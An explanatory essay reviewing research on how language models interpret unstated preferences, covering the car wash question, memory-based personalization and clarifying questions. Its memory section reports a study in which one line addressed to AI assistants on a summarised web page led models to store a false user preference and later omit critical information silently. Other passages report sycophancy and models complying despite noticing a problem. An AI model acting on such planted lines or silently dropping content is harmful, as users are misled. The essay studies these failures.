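GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern, so its correct answers are less impressive than they look. Even for a coffee 10 metres away, it made walking only about two and a half times as probable as driving. This preference for walking was so weak that the need for the car outweighed it at every distance.

These models weighed the need for the car against other factors when they should have treated it as a minimum requirement. In the hotel example, an assistant that treated "It must be quiet" this way might still book a hotel above a bar if the hotel was close and cheap enough.

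The researchers also tried hiding the distance, replacing it with neutral words or contradicting it. Each change moved every model towards driving on the car wash question. The same changes to the words about washing the car had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. The size of the gap depended heavily on the replacement. The distance mattered 1.2 to 19 times as much as the goal with neutral words, and 8.7 to 38 times as much with contradictory ones. Li and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the experiment that varied the distance.

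### Over-reading a mention or overlooking a fact

The models may give these answers because they infer too much from the mention of distance. By Grice's maxims, a user who mentions the distance presumably considers it relevant, so a model may interpret the question as whether 100 metres is too far to walk. The wording encourages this reading, because "Should I walk or drive?" suggests that both would work. A charitable listener might even suppose that the car is already at the car wash, and some of the people who chose walking may have reasoned this way.

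Another explanation is that the models fail to work out what washing a car involves. If so, they would make the same mistake even if the user hadn't mentioned the distance and they had looked it up on a map.

The models don't seem to ignore the car completely, since the need for it weakened the preference for walking in all seven open-weight models. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that February. The model recommended walking in all 20 attempts, but corrected itself in 19 of them when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. That question nearly gives away the answer, so the result shows only that the model could use the need for the car once someone had pointed to it.

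Hiding the distance doesn't show whether a model is over-reading the user's mention of it, because a short distance is a reason to walk whether or not the user mentions it. A better experiment would keep the distance at 100 metres but have the user mention it in one version and a map supply it in the other. A model that recommended walking only in the first version would be over-reading the mention, while one that recommended walking in both would be giving too much weight to distance itself. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Jo varied the facts rather than their source, so they can't separate these two possibilities.

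Researchers can also keep the mention and remove the unstated need. Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions that differed by only a few words. In one scenario they changed "couch" to "lamp", so the item was no longer too heavy to carry. A model that reasons about the need should change its answer when the need disappears. The table shows how often some of the ten models they tested chose the option the need called for, such as taking the car.

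| Model (July 2026) | When the need applied | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a need, but it sometimes kept accounting for a need that no longer existed. All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first. A model can therefore get the car wash question right just because it tends to recommend driving. The human figures make people look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

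The exception was scenarios like the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models answered 73 per cent of these correctly, compared with between 92 and 100 per cent for the other kinds. When the user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

An assistant that books hotels could make either mistake. It might overlook that price matters to a user who mentioned only wanting quiet, or keep looking for a bargain after learning that the user's company is paying.

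One of the paper's smaller experiments does look like over-reading. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. When they added a note about the scenario, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where that requirement no longer applied. This error is somewhat understandable, because people who write grading instructions normally include only what is relevant, which was a reason to treat the note as applicable.

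### How instructions change the answer

Jo wanted to know why an interview-coaching program had answered the car wash question correctly when other systems failed. The program placed several kinds of instruction before the user's question, and Jo tested them separately. One instructed the model to use STAR, a framework for setting out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another listed facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway.

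*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up that March, tested STAR on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and inside the program's full instructions of more than 60 lines.

| Model | Instructions before the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
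| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adviser role and STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside the full instructions, with two different user profiles | 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 |

Information about the car's location helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less than having to state the task first. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. An assistant that first wrote "find a hotel where this user can sleep and get to the conference" might likewise be less likely to overlook the conference.

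Jo blames the later failures on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which pushed the model to answer before reasoning. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The follow-up also ran with the model's extended thinking off, so an assistant that reasons before it replies may avoid this problem.

Both studies used a single question, and the answer was always to drive, so they can't show whether STAR improved the model's reasoning or just made it more likely to recommend driving. The wording of the tasks suggests that it improved reasoning. Li and colleagues tested this directly by adding instructions to both versions of their scenarios. They tried three prompts on each of four models, which told the model to think step by step, list the conditions that had to hold, or break the goal into steps or resources.

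Only one of the 12 combinations clearly helped a model tell the two versions apart. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal widened the gap between its two rates by 4 percentage points. A fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most prominent resource in the scenario was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 allowed for needs that didn't apply 31 percentage points more often than before, and was no better at noticing needs that did apply.

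### Salience bias and irrelevant details

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues gave the name "salience bias" to the tendency to respond to prominent details and overlook what a task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out as described. For example, a user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contained figures that invited a calculation.

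Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of the requests. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 per cent. Some models identified the problem but complied with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 44 per cent of all cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5 per cent.

We can infer little about everyday use from these rates, because Wu and colleagues looked for requests that models would fail. They had a strong model attempt each draft, rewrote the drafts it handled correctly, and kept those it got wrong.

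The models also did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Li and colleagues had found a comparable pattern when they gave 14 models the same scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading detail. Average accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the strong version, 76.1 per cent with the medium and 84.3 per cent with the weak. Their result is better evidence that the detail itself lowered accuracy, because requests with more numbers may also differ in other ways.

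Wu and colleagues argue that the models usually have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. They retested four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1) on cases in which the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When the models were told about the problem, or asked about the underlying fact on its own, more than 90 per cent of their answers were correct. But because the models had already noticed the problem in these cases, the experiment doesn't show what they knew when they did the calculation without objecting.

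An instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised the scores of the two models that received it. But every request was impossible, so the scores don't measure whether the instruction also made the models find fault with sensible requests. Tests with paired scenarios could measure that.

In 2023, as Jo recounts, Shi and colleagues found that a single irrelevant sentence could substantially reduce models' accuracy. In 2024, Levy and colleagues found that models' reasoning began to get worse in prompts of about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far below the models' maximum length. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

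By July 2026, harmless asides seemed to make little difference to models' choices. Li and colleagues added clauses such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover" to their scenarios, and the ten models' choices shifted by at most 2.3 percentage points on average. The models seemed less swayed than the people in the dilution experiments, whose predictions changed noticeably after they read that a student played tennis, though the tasks were very different.

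A short distance is a reason to walk, but a colour is no reason to choose either option. If the same holds for hotels, a user's remark about their aunt's tiled façade should do little harm. A figure is riskier, because someone who mentions that last year's hotel was 200 metres from the venue may get one just as close this year, even if it is noisy.

### Requirements the user leaves out

A request for a hotel leaves many expectations unstated besides price, such as clean sheets and a summary the user can read quickly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet such expectations without being told.

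The study covered three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each task had 20 requirements that at least one of three people considered important, such as reminding travellers about visas. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and omitted the other ten, and automatic checks determined which of the 20 the answers met. The main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all old models now.

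In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. But omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case.

The models were best at guessing unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and reliably met 70.7 per cent of them. They reliably met 22.9 per cent of the requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather. An assistant's default weights may similarly be about right for a typical conference traveller but miss what matters only on some trips, such as a late check-in for someone whose flight lands at midnight.

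A model that meets an unstated expectation today may stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to give answers that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. Across updates to the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Users who have learned that they needn't mention price may therefore find that the next version of their assistant ignores it.

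Stating every requirement also causes problems, because models meet each one less reliably when there are many. When a prompt contained only one requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often for no obvious reason. For instance, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

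In the rational speech act calculations, the only drawback of saying "and cheap" was the effort of typing it. These results suggest that each added criterion also makes the model a little more likely to neglect the rest. Yang and colleagues had a program search for the best set of requirements to state. Its prompts for Llama 3.3 70B were more than 40 per cent shorter than prompts with 19 requirements, and the answers met 3.8 points more of the full list on average.

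Under Horn's R-principle, speakers should likewise leave out what the listener will supply anyway. But a traveller can't test a model hundreds of times, as a program can, and has to guess what it will supply. Yang and colleagues were also studying long prompts that developers write once and use for many customers, so stating an unneeded criterion is likely to do little harm in a hotel request with only three or four.

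### Research agents and incomplete questions

Some assistants, called research agents, spend many steps searching for information before they write a report, so an early misunderstanding can compound. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues examined what happens when users leave something out of their requests to these agents.

They began with two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent called DR Tulu. In 176 cases, a researcher had rewritten a question to add something missing from the first attempt. The first attempt lacked limits such as a period or place in 45 per cent of these cases, precise technical terms in 37 per cent, and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent. Some lacked more than one of these.

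Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests. They gave both versions to DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and scored every answer against the complete question. Removing limits or technical terms significantly lowered the scores of most agents on most tests. Removing preferences had a smaller effect, which was often not statistically significant.

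Preferences may still matter. Only 150 of the questions contained a preference to remove, compared with 477 that contained limits, so a real effect was harder to detect. Many of the preferences were also about the answer itself, such as wanting a detailed comparison, rather than about how to choose between options. In the hotel request, the city and dates are limits, and an agent that didn't know them would produce a useless list. An agent that knew them but didn't know the user was a light sleeper could still find suitable hotels for other people, but they might be too noisy for this user.

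With the incomplete questions, the agents' answers more often failed to address what the user wanted to know, but how well their citations supported their claims did not change significantly. The problem is hard for a user to spot because the answers were still well sourced.

The agents usually did not indicate that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking the user. Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed the omission mainly when it was serious, which would make those questions harder to begin with.

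The agents' searches show where the replacements came from. As the questions became less complete, fewer of the search terms came from the user's words. More came from neither the user nor any document the agent had found, so they probably came from the model's training. This is a research agent's equivalent of using default weights. Removing only the preferences did not significantly change where the search terms came from.

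### Tests of implicature

To weigh a remark sensibly, a model must recognise what the user is trying to do with it. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that each had an unstated purpose, either to get information, to get guidance or to express a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is an indirect request for guidance. They asked 51 people and five models to identify the purpose of each message.

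GPT-4o chose the most common human answer for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22 and GPT-3.5 for 10. A perfect score would not have meant much more, because only about 72 per cent of people chose the most common answer for a typical message.

Hota and Jokinen then gave several models a short description of the kind of purpose behind each message. People rated the replies as more relevant and of higher quality than those written without the description. In a final test, 29 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the description 67.6 per cent of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers had picked the ten pairs from those with large differences in earlier ratings. As with Jo's STAR prompt, the models did better once someone had made the purpose explicit.

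A model can also learn to work out more of this itself. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way of training models to compare what a speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. The model wrote its own practice problems and judged its own answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on three tests, including those for a version of the model trained the same way but without the comparison.

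| Test | Before training | Trained without the comparison | Trained with the comparison | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of implied meaning (PragMega) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Indirect "yes" and "no" answers (Ludwig) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Naming a thing by something associated with it (MetoQA) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The trained model came within a percentage point of people on all three. In an analysis of errors on PragMega, training reduced the number of answers that missed the speaker's intention from 40 to 22, and those that were too literal from 30 to 15. But it did not reduce the number of inferences that went beyond the evidence. Thinking about alternatives seems to help a model look past the literal meaning, but not to keep it from inferring too much. A model that infers too much may take "somewhere quiet would be nice" to mean that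 nothing else matters.

Silence about price is more informative if someone has asked for a full list of criteria. In *Expectations in implicatures*, Ginige Batlle and Rohde tested in 2026 how much a preceding question influences the way ChatGPT 5.2 and people interpret a remark. In one dialogue, Manu says of Toby's house, "It's small." If someone has just asked whether the house is tiny, Manu could have said yes, so his answer suggests that it isn't tiny. The suggestion is weaker if someone only asked whether he had been there. Other dialogues used roundabout wording, such as "electric-powered cutting implements" in a description of John's haircut, to convey that it looked bad.

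The preceding question affected the 35 human participants about equally in both kinds of dialogue. It affected ChatGPT 5.2's interpretation mainly when the wording was roundabout, and comparatively little with words like "small". Ginige Batlle and Rohde take this as a sign that the model relies more on surface cues than people do.

The study is a short conference abstract about one model, and it did not involve preferences. But if an assistant shared this weakness, it might treat "somewhere quiet" the same way whether the user was answering "What are your requirements?" or adding a remark to a finished request. Researchers could test this directly with the three Lisbon hotels by giving a model the hotels' scores, changing only the question before the user's remark, and seeing which hotel it books.

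## How far a remembered preference should reach

Our user's stay in Lisbon ends on 15 May, but an assistant with memory may keep a note of the request. When the user starts a later conversation, the software adds saved notes to the new message before the language model answers. The user asks for a restaurant in June, a flat in September, and then help writing to the landlord. They mentioned quiet while asking for one hotel, and the assistant has to decide how much that remark should count in each task.

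An assistant that remembers a preference has to decide whether it lasts or belonged to one trip, whether it extends to other kinds of choice, and whether to mention it when writing to other people on the user's behalf. The answers can differ for the same preference. If a user booking a hotel mentions being a light sleeper, that will usually stay true for years, and it matters at least as much when choosing a flat. But it is no reason to avoid a lively restaurant, and a landlord who is told about it might expect complaints.

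### What a stored note leaves out

Memory systems often store short summaries instead of the user's own words. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces instructions for a model to write each item as "a concise English declarative memory", based on those of the memory system Mem0. A model following them might reduce the hotel request to "User prefers quiet places."

If a user says "I'm a light sleeper" and the assistant saves this as "Prefers quiet places", the note drops the reason for the preference, which was the best guide to its scope. The original remark applies to hotels, flats and overnight trains, but not to restaurants. The note covers restaurants too, and it would count against a hotel on a street that is loud only by day.

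The profile also omits the question under discussion. The user volunteered the remark, so their silence about price meant little. But under the heading "Hotel preferences", the single word "quiet" looks like a full answer to "What matters to you in a hotel?" An assistant that reads it months later may adopt the exhaustive reading, that only quiet matters, although the user gave it no reason to.

The stored note also omits the wording that showed how strong the preference was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a memory system writes "User prefers quiet places" about 100 users. Twenty of them said that quiet mattered more than anything else, 50 said it would be nice, and 30 mentioned noise only while apologising for a missed call. Suppose their words justify giving quiet a weight of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 when choosing a hotel, and that these weights favour hotels A, B and C respectively. An assistant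 with only the note can't tell the groups apart. If it uses the average weight of 0.4, it will book B for everyone, which is wrong for half of them.

According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), memory systems tend to lose hedges, dates and mentions of who said something, because developers tune the systems to keep notes short and these details rarely contain the answer to a later question. The paper cites an analysis by Kwon, in which 55 per cent of notes based on hearsay in conversations no longer showed how reliable the claim was, compared with 7 per cent of notes based on business emails.

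Forgetting who expressed a preference can be worse than forgetting how tentatively it was expressed. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users asked models to summarise a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. In every trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro then saved a note that the user preferred very short answers and did not want warnings. Afterwards, 93 per cent of Gemini's answers about everyday decisions and 84 per cent of DeepSeek's left out something critical, almost always without any sign of the omission.

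Some systems fix the scope of a preference before the next request arrives. *Leto* (2026) keeps a profile of what is true of the user regardless of the request, and merges related facts to keep it short. Once the remark about quiet is in such a profile, the assistant may well apply it to restaurants.

Other researchers try to keep more context. The instructions in *Tailored to you* (2026) call for notes such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue", and *ContextFact* (2026) stores each fact with the parts of the conversation that support it. For our user, "sleeps lightly, so asked for a quiet hotel in Lisbon" would be a much better note and only a few words longer.

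### Preferences that expire

Being a light sleeper is a lasting trait, but the user may have wanted quiet only for this trip, perhaps because they were giving a talk. Still, a general description suggests that the speaker is thinking beyond the present choice. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) gives a model rules for discarding remarks that are useful only for the next few minutes, such as "I'm almost there". A preference about one trip lasts longer than that, so the assistant still has to work out when it stops applying.

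*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise that an interest has ended. The researchers built 200 artificial users from records of more than a million real social media interactions over 30 days. Some interests had a natural end, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, and the researchers questioned the models after that point. When GPT-5.5 had a written profile of the user, it still relied on the expired interest in 25.7 per cent of its answers. When it used Mem0, which retrieves individual facts that resemble the request, the figure was 51.4 per cent. A stored fact about a cruise can closely match a question about holidays even after the cruise is over.

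Of 1,554 interests that users sustained for a while, 77 per cent kept recurring and 13 per cent faded. The data cover only a month, which is too short to show how many would have lasted a year.

To build the profiles, Jiang and colleagues required far more evidence for a lasting preference than for a short-term one. Likes, saves and other deliberate actions earned one point each, and an interest needed 20 points to count as lasting but only 3 to count as short-term. A like is weaker evidence than a remark, so an assistant needn't wait for a user to mention being a light sleeper 20 times. But separate standards for lasting and short-term preferences make sense for remarks too. "Somewhere quiet would be nice", said once, is decent evidence of what the user wants for that trip but weak evidence of a lasting preference.

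### Other kinds of choice

Even a lasting preference may not apply to the request at hand. If our user asks for a hotel for a colleague, the note about quiet is still true but should not affect the recommendation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of case with 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair kept the stored preference and the wording of the request the same but changed the circumstances, such as who the recommendation was for. The preference should have guided the answer in only one of the two situations, but models kept applying it in both, even with a stricter prompt.

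Applying a known preference where it is irrelevant or unwanted is a form of over-personalization. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, distinguish three kinds:

- Irrelevance: bringing up the user's interests when the question doesn't call for them, as when a keen cook asks about internet protocols.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user's beliefs, memories or values at the expense of accuracy.
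- Repetition: giving nearly the same answer to different questions.

Six models answered 1,700 questions, with and without memory. Adding memory lowered scores by between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent, depending on the model and the memory system. The table shows some results for GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| What the questions tested | No memory | Simple retrieval of past conversations | MemU, which summarises what it knows about the user |
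|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the user out of unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| The same, when the question only seems related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Avoiding repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Resisting the user's factual errors | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| All questions | 83.1 | 56.0 | 40.5 |

The first two rows make memory look worse than it is, because a model without memory can't mention the user's hobbies even if its judgement is poor. The fall in resistance to factual errors is more worrying, since a model can agree with a mistake whether or not it knows anything about the user.

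Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved notes even when the user's question was unrelated to them. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when producing the next word. After adjusting for length, the notes received on average more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the pattern resembles salience bias within a single request, except that the prominent detail comes from an earlier conversation.

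A remembered preference can also do harm by removing options from an answer without appearing in it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 people. They pooled the options from all the answers, about 20 per question, and used a language model to identify which would be useful to each person. Human checkers agreed with its choices about 84 per cent of the time.

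Across the 13 models, answers included an average of 81 per cent of the useful options when the model had no personal information about the user. The share fell to 55 per cent when the model could retrieve past conversations, 43 per cent when it had a profile of the user and 40 per cent when it had both. The useful options omitted varied with attributes such as the user's age, gender and physical health.

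Most travellers would rather see three hotels than twenty, so a short list can be useful, but the user can't tell what it leaves out. An assistant that shows our user only quiet hotels will never find out that they would happily have taken earplugs to hotel C. Its records will also show that the user always stays somewhere quiet, which will seem to confirm the note. The assistant should therefore give little weight to past bookings made from options it chose itself.

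### Writing to other people

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ignore unsuitable preferences when writing formal messages. They gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users, each with five preferences about style, such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". The models wrote messages for 39 situations, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited each situation, and the test included only cases on which all three agreed. They judged, for example, that a message to a tax official could include bold type but not jokes.

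The table shows how often four of the models used each kind of preference, first by default and then when told to use only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Suitable, default | Unsuitable, default | Suitable, with instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
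| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |

In one failure, a model used the style of a school newsletter to set out the details of a legal dispute for a lawyer. All ten models could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so forgetting did not cause such errors.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply preferences more readily where they fit also apply them more readily where they don't. Mistral 7B, for instance, used relatively few unsuitable preferences (38 per cent) but also few suitable ones (50 per cent). But the four models in the table used suitable preferences about equally often by default, while Gemini 3 Pro used unsuitable ones more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. So models differ in how well they distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, as well as in how readily they apply preferences at all.

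The preferences in this test were about how a message should sound, so the test doesn't show how often a model would mention a user's light sleep to a landlord. But the same distinction applies. The user's light sleep is worth mentioning in an email asking a hotel for a room at the back, but not in one telling conference organisers about a late arrival.

### Preferences that assistants forget or don't use

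Assistants also make the opposite mistake of ignoring preferences that should apply. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions to which an ordinary answer would probably conflict with a preference the user had stated earlier. For example, a user might say that they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of conversation, most of the models tested followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time.

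Those models are now old, and some of them only needed prompting. A reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on restaurant questions from 7 to 91 per cent. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, but o1-preview still reached 98 per cent with it.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, separated forgetting a preference from failing to use it. For each of 1,000 preferences, they asked a direct question, such as whether the user had seasonal allergies, and set a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best of the 16 systems they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

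Recall depended heavily on how the user had revealed a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99 per cent of preferences that users had stated directly, 80 per cent of those it had to infer from conversations about a related subject, and only 49 per cent of those that came up in passing, for instance in an email that the user wanted help polishing. Passing mentions were the hardest to recall for every type of system in the study. If our user mentions light sleep only while apologising for a missed call, the assistant may well fail to recall it when booking a hotel.

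Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0, running on GPT-4o-mini, recalled a preference but failed to act on it. When the preference had come up in passing, showing the model the original conversation fixed only 11 per cent of the failures. Giving it a plain statement of the preference instead fixed another 70 per cent.

A bare statement of a preference is easier for a model to use, at least for one as weak as GPT-4o-mini, but it contains less information about when the preference applies. A memory note that states the preference first and then gives the context might have both advantages.

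### Can one adjustment cure both failures?

Making an assistant apply all its remembered preferences more readily would make it ignore fewer of them but over-personalize more, and making it apply them less readily would do the reverse. Several remedies work roughly like this. The prompts Zhao and colleagues tried made models follow preferences more often, but also led them to invent some. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. The most effective improved over-personalization scores by up to 20 per cent, but often lowered scores on an ordinary memory test, by as much as 8.5 per cent. Those that left memory intact improved over-personalization scores by 6.7 per cent at most.

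An assistant that was better at judging when a preference applies could reduce both failures. In clear cases, a simple instruction helps a lot. In the test by Yoon and colleagues, an average of 1.7 of a user's five preferences suited a message and 3.3 did not. By default, Gemini 3 Pro would use about 1.5 suitable and 2.9 unsuitable preferences per message. With the instruction, it would use about 1.4 and 0.4. Simply making it use all preferences less often would have cut both numbers substantially.

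But those messages were formal, and the researchers had removed every case their judges disagreed on. Stricter prompting did not solve the problem in Lu and colleagues' cases, which depended on the circumstances of the request.

Instructions also work better on some kinds of over-personalization than on others. A model can easily delete a mention of the user's job, but this doesn't restore options that it never generated. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the score for avoiding irrelevant personal details from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But the share of useful options in its answers rose only from 31 to 39 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when it had no personal information.

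It may help to work out what the request needs before consulting the notes. In *Remembered as Brief*, a one-line instruction made silent omissions rare, but most of the missing content was still left out. When the models listed the essential points before applying the user's profile, four of the five restored more of that content. A hotel assistant could similarly start with hotels that would suit a typical traveller and then use the note to rank them, which would at least keep hotel C in the comparison.

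The same change can also affect two models differently. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a user's full history with a written profile, GPT-5.5's score for avoiding over-personalization fell from 75.4 to 71.0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57.0 to 69.9.

### What users accept

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that a language model made about them from their own past chats. They were generally more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

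Several participants objected to how broadly the system applied what it remembered. One complained that it had turned a single request into a habit: "I only asked you one time." Another had brainstormed ideas for a course, and the system inferred a personal interest in acting. A third wanted the assistant to use some information within one chat and then forget it.

Participants rated 166 inferences about themselves as accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

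Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform would use the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the user's behalf. Our user might therefore be glad that the assistant remembers they sleep lightly, but want it to ask before sharing that with another company's booking system.

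The participants were few and very familiar with AI, and they rated inferences rather than answers based on them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers that used their stored memories to respond to their own questions. They did not consistently prefer these to answers without memories, and they liked heavy personalization less. Automatic judges favoured the answers with memories more often than the participants did. Training an assistant with such judges may therefore make it mention remembered details more often than users would like.

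## Whether to ask, assume or hedge

When neither a user's words nor their history shows how much quiet matters to them, an assistant can ask. But someone who delegates a booking hopes to save effort and may not welcome a list of questions. The assistant therefore has to estimate how much an answer would improve its choice of hotel and decide whether that justifies interrupting the user.

### What a question is worth

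Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant gives the exhaustive reading of the hotel request a probability of 0.1, the salient reading 0.6 and the incidental reading 0.3. To find a hotel's expected score, it multiplies the hotel's total on each reading by the probability of that reading and adds up the results:

- Hotel A: (0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 6.25) + (0.3 × 4) = 5.95
- Hotel B: (0.1 × 7) + (0.6 × 7) + (0.3 × 7) = 7.00
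- Hotel C: (0.1 × 3) + (0.6 × 5.75) + (0.3 × 7.4) = 5.97

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book B. If it learned the right reading first, it would book A, B or C accordingly, and its expected score would be (0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 7) + (0.3 × 7.4) = 7.42. Asking is therefore worth at most 0.42 points.

The value of asking is no higher because B is seldom far from the best hotel for this user, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that another is better. On the incidental reading, the user would lose only 0.4 points by staying at B instead of C, which contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the value of asking. The exhaustive reading is the least likely, but it contributes most of the value, 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, because the user would lose 3 points by missing A.

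"Does quiet matter more to you than to most travellers?" is a natural follow-up, but it is worth only 0.12 because it just separates the incidental reading from the other two. Asking "Would you pay more and stay farther out for a silent hotel?" is worth 0.30 because the answer shows whether the exhaustive reading is right.

Researchers call this quantity the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for conversations in general. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *q* a possible question, *r* the user's reply, *y* an outcome the assistant could produce, and U(*y*) how much the user would value it. In slightly different notation, the value of asking *q* is:

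V(*q* | *h*) = E[max over *y* of E[U(*y*) | *h*, *q*, *r*]] − max over *y* of E[U(*y*) | *h*]

E is the average over whatever the assistant doesn't know. The first term is the expected score if the assistant hears the reply and then acts on it as well as it can, and the second is the highest expected score it can get without asking.

The figure of 0.42 assumes that the reply always identifies the right reading. If it does so only 80 per cent of the time, and points to each of the other two readings 10 per cent of the time, the question is worth only about 0.1. Even if the reply suggested that quiet was incidental, booking B would still be marginally better, so that reply would not change the assistant's choice.

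### When asking pays

The value of a question depends on how the assistant's uncertainty is spread across the readings. The probabilities below are again invented.

| Situation | Exhaustive | Salient | Incidental | Best hotel without asking | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B | 0.42 |
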